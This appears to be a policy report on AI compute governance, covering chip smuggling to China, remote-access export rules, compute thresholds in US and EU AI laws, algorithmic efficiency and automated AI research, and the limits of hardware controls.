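Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of the controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. It blends an estimate of about 530,000, based on evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply, with one of about 700,000, based on evidence of sales inside China.

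Both estimates involve a lot of guesswork. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for about 90% of that. One is a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other concerns chips that appear to be missing from data centres run by the Singaporean company Megaspeed. Most of the allegations haven't been proved in court. To allow for undetected cases, Epoch assumes that journalists and investigators have found between 10% and 80% of the total.

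The newsletter ChinaTalk similarly estimated 452,000. But ChinaTalk started from an earlier estimate by CNAS, and Epoch took part of its method from CNAS too, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would provide. Customs records are more independent evidence. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Countries' trade figures often differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling, but this gap is large, and the category includes the restricted chips.

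Whether 660,000 chips is a lot depends on what the controls are for. An extra 3% of the world's compute does little to close the gap between China and the United States. But those chips could, in principle, do sixteen training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time. The controls could therefore slow China at the frontier without stopping it from developing capabilities that require training runs of that size.

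### Renting chips abroad

The smuggling estimates don't include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate, a rule BIS restated in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But Chinese developers could generally still rent such chips.

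An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence.

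"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 30% of peak speed, those chips would take about 14 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only seven weeks to complete one of 10²⁴. The rule is therefore well suited to keeping rented clusters out of frontier training, but much less suited to blocking capabilities that developers can already reach with less compute.

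The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt, though exporters must report the transactions. The rule also formally rescinds most of the 2025 diffusion framework, including its control on model weights. The United States has therefore tightened its control over chips while giving up a legal tool for controlling the models trained on them.

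It is too early to measure the effect, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Much will depend on enforcement, because a government can have leverage and not use it. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its list of restricted companies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts reports that the department had delayed the Megaspeed listing for months, despite pressure from other officials.

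### Did the controls hold China back?

On one reading of this record, the controls have kept Chinese developers far short of the compute they would otherwise have. The American share of new compute is rising. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

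A large gap doesn't show that the controls caused it. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they would probably buy fewer chips even without the controls. Beijing's own import restrictions have also reduced supply. Prices are better evidence that the controls matter. Epoch AI notes that diverted servers can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and few buyers would pay that if they could legally get as many as they wanted. The limits on lithography machines are also a main reason SMIC can't make denser chips.

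The other reading is that the controls spurred China to build its own chips and find more efficient methods. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, has argued that tighter controls speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American chips. Domestic chips now make up more than half of the Chinese market, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026). Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

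Huawei's larger share of the Chinese market is weak evidence of technical progress, because Nvidia can hardly sell its best chips there. Huawei's revenue growth of 60% is also unremarkable. If the compute its chips provide per dollar improves at the industry's average rate, the total compute it sells will rise about 2.4-fold, close to the growth in compute sold worldwide. Huawei would then maintain its position but not gain on Nvidia.

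Chinese chips are more competitive for running models than for training them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* explains that training depends mostly on raw computing power, where Nvidia's advantage is greatest. The speed of running a model often depends instead on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI found that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips had grown by about 24% a year since 2017, compared with 13% for other chips. Chip controls may therefore still limit who can train a frontier model after they no longer limit who can run one.

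The claim about efficient methods is harder to test. IAPS quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who wrote after DeepSeek's R1 release that "scarcity fosters innovation". IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would put tariffs on imported AI chips and companies would sell theirs. That is a good answer to the claim that scarcity helps China overall, but scarcity could still have made Chinese developers more efficient than they would otherwise have been. If so, the benefits also reach groups outside China, including some the controls never targeted, because DeepSeek publishes many of its methods.

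Both readings could be right, in which case it matters which effect is larger. Rhodium projects the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms under two policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the big US cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws permission to export the H200.

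| US policy | 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese chipmaking | 2030, strong growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More permissive | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |

If Chinese chipmaking grows equally fast under both policies, strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in 2030: 17× instead of 5× if that growth is slow, or 5× instead of 3× if it is strong. But if strict enforcement causes the strong growth, the fair comparison is between strict enforcement with strong growth (bottom right) and looser enforcement with slow growth (middle of the row above). The lead is 5× in both cases, so strict enforcement would not have increased it by 2030, though it would still have widened the gap in 2027.

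This would require US policy to explain most of the difference between weak and strong growth, which seems unlikely. China's chipmakers mainly lack advanced lithography machines and memory, and selling China more finished chips wouldn't give them either. Beijing also restricted H20 imports soon after Washington allowed them again, which suggests it will pursue self-reliance whether or not American chips are available.

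The difference between the best and worst of Rhodium's outcomes for the United States looks smaller when measured in time. If each country's largest training runs are proportional to its total compute, the lag formula used earlier turns a 17-fold gap into about 13 months at g = 3, and a threefold gap into 5 months. At g = 10, the lags are 9 and 3 months. The two outcomes therefore differ by roughly five to eight months. Anthropic and others who want stricter controls think even a short lead could be decisive if AI systems soon start building their own successors. Huang and his allies expect AI-assisted research to be another step in normal development, in which case a few months would matter much less.

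## What happens to rules that set a fixed compute threshold?

Bigger budgets and cheaper chips push more models above a fixed compute threshold every year, while better methods let developers reach the same ability with compute below it. Legislators have mostly kept their original numbers and added other tests, such as a developer's revenue. These tests help exclude models that the law covers needlessly, but they do little about capable models that the law misses.

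### The thresholds in law

Most American thresholds use the figure from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which in October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Three states and a draft federal bill have since used the same number. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Revenue test | Main duties | Status |
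|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | None | Report training runs to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million for the strictest duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model; report incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
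| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million for the strictest duties | Like California's, but report incidents within 72 hours | Amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million for the strictest duties | Like New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (House draft) | 10²⁶ | $50 million for any duties, $500 million for the strictest | Like California's, plus an independent audit every six months | Discussion draft, released June 2026 |

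President Trump revoked the executive order a month before xAI released Grok 3, the first model to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, notes that developers have basic documentation and copyright duties above a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

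California's law has two tiers. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, or started to, must publish a basic report with each new model of that size and tell the state about serious incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

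New York's amended law (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) repeats most of this almost word for word. Illinois also requires developers to pay an outside auditor to check their compliance, which no other state does, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The House draft would stop states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress passed it in that form, one federal threshold would replace three identical state ones.

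### More models above the line

CSIS reports that in May 2026, Epoch AI's data included three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's threshold therefore covered about eighteen known models and the American one covered three. Both counts are probably too low, because few leading companies publish their training compute.

CSIS infers that California's strictest duties apply only to xAI and OpenAI, which is probably also too narrow. The law covers developers that have started a large enough training run, even if they haven't finished it, and it counts the later stages of training, which outside estimates often leave out.

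The number of models above a fixed threshold will grow quickly if training budgets do. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. No model on the market had reached that threshold when the Biden administration chose it.

Cheaper chips add to the problem. According to Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $70–100 million. If a dollar has since bought 49% more computing each year, the same run now costs about $30–45 million. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that had cost at least $100 million in compute, and the first version of New York's law had a similar minimum. At current rates, a fixed dollar minimum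 corresponds to about 50% more FLOP each year. New York removed its minimum in March 2026 to match California.

Whether the extra models are a mistake depends on what the law is for. If it is meant to cover only frontier models, a rule that covers 200 models has failed. But better algorithms will let a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030 produce a more capable model than a run of the same size did in 2025. If the 2025 model was dangerous enough to need a safety framework, the 2030 one probably is too, unless society has built better defences by then. In that case, it may be correct to cover hundreds of models, even if doing so is inconvenient.

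The harm from covering too many models also depends on what the rule requires. A short public report costs a developer little, especially in California, which accepts the documentation that companies already publish with their models. Yearly audits cost more. A mistake would be much more serious under a ban on training above a fixed amount of compute, as some proposed international caps would impose.

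### Capable models below the line

Suppose a capability took exactly 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023. We can compare the compute needed to train it three years later with the compute a frontier training run would use by then if frontier compute grew fivefold a year.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the same capability, falling threefold a year | 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²³ |
| Compute for the same capability, falling tenfold a year | 10²⁵ | 10²² |
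| Compute for a frontier model, growing fivefold a year | 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

At the slower rate, the 16 H100s from the earlier example could reproduce the 2023 capability in about two years. At the faster rate, they would need less than three weeks, and the model would fall below even the EU's 10²³ threshold for basic duties.

Legislators would have had to cut the threshold at least 27-fold by now to keep covering the same capability, but raise it more than a hundredfold to keep covering only the frontier. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year and frontier training compute grows fivefold, the two thresholds differ by a factor of (5g)ᵗ after t years. After three years, that factor is about 3,400 at g = 3 and 125,000 at g = 10. A single threshold can't serve both goals, so legislators have to choose one before more frequent updates can help.

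Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, roughly matched GPT-5 with about a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-5 above the EU's threshold and K2.5 below it. The EU therefore presumes that GPT-5 poses systemic risk but makes no such presumption about K2.5, although anyone can download K2.5 and remove its safeguards.

The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in American laws can cover a company's older model and miss its newer, generally stronger one. On the same estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is above the threshold and GPT-5 is below it. OpenAI would still count as a large developer in California because it trained GPT-4.5. But the duty to publish a report with each release applies only to models above the threshold, so it might not apply to GPT-5. The uncertainty in these estimates is also a problem, because GPT-5 could be above the threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether the law covers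 one of the best-known models in the world.

### What training compute leaves out

Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do when much of its computation happens at inference. A reasoning model's ability depends partly on how long it works on a problem, so the same weights can be harmless with little inference compute and dangerous with much more. A developer might test a model at release and find nothing alarming, but a year later someone else could make it dangerous by using a hundred times more compute per task. A training threshold would not apply to that change because it involves no new training.

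Compute governance keeps some leverage here because heavy inference also takes chips. A model performs about two operations per token for each weight it uses. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, so it needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. If each copy produced 50 tokens a second and the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, the hardware needed would be roughly as follows:

| Use | H100s needed |
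|---|---|
| One attack using 100 million tokens | 1 for about 7 hours |
| 10,000 copies running continuously | About 120 |
| 1 million copies running continuously | About 12,000 |

These are minimum figures for the arithmetic alone. The model's weights don't fit in one H100's memory, and limited memory bandwidth usually keeps chips from running this fast. The differences between the rows still show that a regulator that watches large clusters could notice a company running a million AI workers, but has almost no chance of noticing a single attack.

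A badly chosen rule might not cover even the million copies. Besides setting a training threshold, Executive Order 14110 required operators to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s. Rules on cloud customers or chip sales would be more useful for overseeing inference than any training threshold.

Distillation raises a different problem, because it is unclear whether the compute used to train the stronger "teacher" model should count towards the student's total. California counts the compute used for fine-tuning and other changes a developer makes to an existing model, but a distilled student is arguably a new model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, warns that a developer could train a large teacher, distil it into a smaller model with frontier capabilities, and keep the smaller model outside the law.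 Counting the teacher's compute would close that gap only if the developer knows the figure, and a company that trains on the outputs of a rival's model generally doesn't know it.

New York's original law tried to address small, powerful models by covering distilled models as a separate category, but the March amendments removed that category. CSIS thinks legislators probably realised that other techniques could also produce such models, which a clause about distillation would miss.

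Harned described a similar loophole in the EU, where a company might keep a large teacher model off the European market and sell only the student. That now looks harder to do. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the EU's law. The EU can also classify a model by its benchmark results, regardless of how much compute went into it.

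When a developer builds on an existing model, it is even less clear how much compute counts toward the threshold. Curl reads California's law as adding the base model's training compute to whatever a later developer uses for fine-tuning. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively, could then become a frontier developer by adapting a sufficiently large one for customer service. Airbnb might not know it had, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed Qwen's training compute. But if the base model's compute doesn't count, companies could adapt open-weight models and deploy near-frontier systems with little oversight. As a compromise, Curl proposes counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business.

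Developers can also combine models without further training. Harned describes researchers who linked six openly available models, none trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, into a system that beat GPT-4o on a test of chat responses. This is weak evidence about dangerous skills because the test measures which answers an automated judge prefers. But it does show that one model's training compute may not measure the system people use.

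### Is a rough filter good enough?

The best-known case against thresholds is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so legislators who rely on a threshold overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She concluded that thresholds in their existing form were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. She preferred thresholds that change with the field and measures that combine compute with other signs of risk.

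Lennart Heim and Koessler had set out the main defence two months earlier, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and shouldn't be the only basis for deciding what precautions a developer takes. They would use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models can then determine the precautions. They considered compute better than the alternatives for this initial selection because it tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it.

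*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes nearly the same position and gives an example that supports both sides. OpenAI's smaller models scored close to zero on arithmetic while it was developing GPT-3, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Nobody could have chosen that number in advance, which supports Hooker's view. But if large models sometimes acquire abilities that nobody expected, regulators have a reason to examine each new model that is larger than its predecessors. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because a test gives no credit for answers that are nearly right. However, many dangers depend on whether a model gets the whole task right.

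Hooker's objection to fixed thresholds has held up very well. GPT-5 falls below the American threshold while the weaker GPT-4.5 is above it, K2.5 falls below the European one, and reasoning models have made capability depend more on inference. Her broader pessimism about compute has held up less well. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Anthropic's Mythos, the model that most alarmed the US government this year, reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and Anthropic is one of the companies that spend the most on compute. A regulator looking for new dangers would still do well to start with the largest training runs.

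The threshold can still work as a filter for that purpose, but closer testing corrects only one of the two kinds of error. It can clear a harmless model that the threshold catches, but a dangerous model that the threshold misses never gets the closer test, so nobody discovers the mistake. Efficiency gains mostly cause the second kind of error. Describing the threshold as a first step is therefore a good reply to complaints about excessive regulation, but a poor reply to the worry that dangerous capabilities need less and less compute.

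The defence also assumes a serious second step. In California, the developer does its own risk assessment and only has to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. From 2028, the Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law, which isn't the same as testing whether its model is dangerous. The EU comes closest to what Heim and Koessler described, since the Commission can now evaluate a model itself.

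### Changing the number

Article 51(3) of the EU's law requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission doesn't appear to have used this power. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Maldonado, writing after the governor of Illinois signed that state's law in July, still gives the EU threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP.

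There are fair reasons to hesitate before changing the threshold. Developers plan large training runs well in advance and want to know which rules will apply, and a change in either direction has drawbacks. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. This fits the wording of the Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But on Epoch AI's estimates, the increase would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from GPT-5, and K2.5 would be even further below the threshold.

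A better way to handle models like K2.5 is for the European AI Office to use its power to designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The EU can then regulate an unusually efficient model without lowering the threshold for everyone. But someone has to notice the model first, and if its developer has already published the weights, restricting it in Europe won't retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

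California's regulators cannot change which developers SB 53 covers. An early version of the bill gave the attorney general that power. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators replaced it with a yearly report from the state's Department of Technology, and also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute meets the first two criteria better than a capability test does, so the report seems more likely to recommend a different compute threshold than to recommend replacing compute with another measure.

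California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that its focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", but the law he signed a year later uses the same 10²⁶ figure as SB 1047.

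### Testing revenue, capability or the company

Revenue tests are the most common addition. They spare academics and small businesses from the heaviest duties, and authorities can check revenue more easily than compute. But a company's revenue isn't closely related to how dangerous its models are. A well-funded laboratory could spend billions of dollars on research before it had a product, and it would escape the strictest state duties unless it had a rich parent company. The House draft imposes no duties on companies with less than $50 million in revenue, so it might not cover the laboratory at all.

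Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute thresholds do. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing centre, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would treat K2.5 and GPT-5 the same if they performed alike, regardless of how much compute each had used. But nobody can test a model until it exists, so a developer wouldn't know in advance whether the law applied, and a regulator would learn of the danger only after training. Someone would also have to test every plausible model, including those from developers who want to avoid detection.

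Existing laws already combine compute and capability thresholds to some extent. California requires large developers to define the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to explain what they will do when a model reaches them. Compute determines which developers must run the tests, and what they do next depends on the model's capabilities. Each company chooses its own capability levels, which weakens the requirement.

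Another option is to regulate the company, regardless of how much compute a particular model took. A pending Michigan bill does this in part. CSIS reports that it would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent more than $100 million on models over the previous year. The test of yearly spending would count the many experiments behind a cheap final training run, which a threshold for a single model ignores. California could also easily apply its reporting duty to every major release from a company that has ever crossed the threshold, which would cover GPT-5 whichever estimate of its compute is right.

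The US government already deals with the leading AI companies individually. According to CSIS, CAISI has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. These agreements are voluntary, but they don't depend on FLOP counts, so efficiency gains can't make them obsolete. Officials evidently don't need a threshold to act against a model they already know about, either. In June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

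Courts may not need a fixed compute threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a judge could treat a very large training run as evidence that a developer should have foreseen serious harm. The judge could compare the run's size with what was normal at the time instead of applying a threshold set in 2023.

Company-based rules work best while a few firms lead the field, and they could keep working as long as frontier models stay expensive to develop. They are much less useful when an unknown developer, or one in a country that won't cooperate, reproduces an older frontier model for a small fraction of the original cost.

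## Can the loss of leverage be slowed?

Governments could try to slow the loss of leverage instead of repeatedly adapting their rules to it. Controls on chips can slow their spread. These controls would also slow the development of better algorithms if researchers needed a lot of compute to discover them, but many past discoveries took surprisingly little.

### Do limits on compute slow the search for better methods?

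Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and noted how powerful the researchers' hardware was.

The totals are often tiny by current standards. The paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's older P100 chips. The 16 H100s from the earlier example could repeat all of its experiments in under two hours. A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers can check that they work without training a whole model. Some of these still need many chips for a short time. The experiments for ZeRO, a method for dividing the memory that training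 needs among many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Among the innovations that did involve training models, the compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Chip performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, the median innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and the median hardware used will be about 1,000 H100s.

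Barnett then counted how many of the innovations various compute caps would have ruled out. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. He concludes that caps alone probably won't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls probably won't slow it in rival states, which already have enough chips for this kind of research. Caps may become more effective as experiments use more compute.

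The study probably underestimates how much compute research takes. It counts only published experiments, not failed ones, and often misses later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models. It also covers only two open models and their predecessors, so it leaves out whatever OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep secret. The later stages of training are excluded too. But researchers under a cap would adapt. They could run smaller experiments, drop weak ideas sooner or run the same chips for longer, so an eight-chip cap might have blocked fewer than half of the innovations.

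A simple count also gives every innovation equal weight. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable ones need large amounts of compute. His team at the University of Chicago reviewed past improvements and tested several on a small version of GPT-2. Together, three improvements that help at any scale cut the compute needed about 3.5-fold. Improvements that depend on scale, above all the transformer, can cut it 10- to 50-fold or more in large models, and Josephson thinks they account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. Small tests can miss such improvements. When researchers introduced multi-query attention, which saves memory, in 2019, they tested it mainly on models too small to run short of memory, so its value wasn't obvious until models grew.

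Josephson's classification rests partly on a reading of the literature, and his own experiments used a single small model. A gain that grows with scale can also be visible at a small scale. For example, the transformer is the most important item on his list, but researchers needed only eight old chips to introduce it, and it already beat the older LSTM in the tiny models that Gundlach and colleagues trained.

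Small experiments are probably better at producing promising ideas than at showing which ones will work at large scale. Anson Ho of Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If identifying the ideas that scale is the main obstacle, a cap that applied to everyone would slow progress more than Barnett's count suggests. A cap on followers alone would slow it less, because the leaders would still run the large tests and followers could copy the ideas that passed.

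### What if AI does the research?

Human researchers may soon stop setting the pace of AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the methods for building AI, producing better systems that do more and better research. They calculate that if models reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer would have enough compute to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

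Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, the automated workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, they expect progress to become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

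If algorithms improved ten times faster than they do now, the fall from 10²⁶ FLOP to what 16 H100s can do in a year would take about seven months instead of 5.7 years if g is now 3, or about three months instead of 2.7 years if g is now 10. But at first only the company that had automated its research would have the new methods, and other developers would benefit only if someone published, copied or stole them. Automation might therefore give governments more influence over new capabilities for a while, because a handful of companies would have most of them, but much less time to act once the methods spread.

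A shortage of compute could prevent this acceleration. An automated laboratory needs chips to run its AI researchers, test their ideas and train the next model, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats each of these as a separate possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models only the chips that run the researchers, so its results don't cover cases where experiments or training limit progress.

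The severity of the bottleneck depends on how well extra researchers can make up for missing compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A simple version of their standard formula gives research output R from experimental compute K and research labour L:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 while the compute for experiments stays the same.

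| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 2 | 266-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| Close to 0 | None |

The best available estimates fall at both ends of this table. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds in its baseline model that compute and labour substitute for each other easily. But when it accounts for experiments having to grow with frontier models, it finds that σ is about 0. The data on research compute and wages are too limited to determine which estimate is right.

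Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this. Ho leans towards believing there is a strong bottleneck, but points out that it may not apply to improvements in training data. He still puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year at roughly 15%.

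According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted, up from low single digits before February 2025. Each engineer contributed eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

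Anthropic regularly tests Claude on efficiency by giving it code that trains a small model and asking it to make the code run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The test has a fixed goal and a clear measure of success, which makes it much easier than deciding what to research.

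Another experiment hints at the compute bottleneck. Anthropic gave AI agents the open safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents used only about $18,000 of compute, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. One case is weak evidence, but this is what we would expect if ideas were becoming cheaper to produce while large-scale tests remained expensive.

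It isn't clear that automation has sped up AI progress overall. The think tank IFP reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos models were on a steeper trend in the company's own tests, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no acceleration. A newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, has since scored above Epoch AI's earlier trend, but one release can't show whether automated research was the reason.

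### What can controls on hardware slow?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett recommends several measures that would keep chips easier to control without restricting what developers do today. Each addresses a different way that chips escape oversight.

Governments could record existing chips and track new ones from factory to destination. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think this would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, while a developer could spread a training run over many small, hard-to-find sites.

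Someone then has to check that the chips stay where they should. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras, but they would need access. The alternative is to check each chip's location remotely. Several servers send the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the servers time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means that the chip is at most 150 kilometres from that server. The main weakness is that an owner who extracts the key can have another device answer while the chip is somewhere else. Barnett wants new chips to stop working unless they can prove their location.

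Governments could also discourage direct sales of advanced chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power over the internet instead. Small users would still have access to the chips, which would stay in a few large data centres. However, this would make everyone else more dependent on a few cloud companies.

Finally, export controls on chipmaking machines can delay the entry of new chip producers. Barnett would allow these machines only in countries likely to cooperate with later inspections. IFP also recommends tighter American and allied controls on the machines, mainly to extend the US lead.

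| Measure | What it slows | What it doesn't affect |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Growth in the number of chips nobody can account for | The falling compute requirement |
| Location verification | Smuggling and secret resale | What owners do with chips at approved sites |
| Cloud access in place of sales | The spread of chips to many small owners | Chips that small owners already have |
| Concentrated chipmaking equipment | New supply from outside the tracked system | Chips already made |

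Even perfect control of hardware would only delay the loss of leverage. Suppose someone's untracked chips can do a five-hundredth of the training that a dangerous capability requires. If their stock grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, and g is 3, they will be able to do all of that training in 2.7 years. If governments stop the stock from growing at all, it will take 5.7 years. Controlling hardware alone gains less time when methods improve faster. At g = 10, stopping the stock's growth extends the time from 1.8 years to 2.7.

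### An agreement that also restricts research

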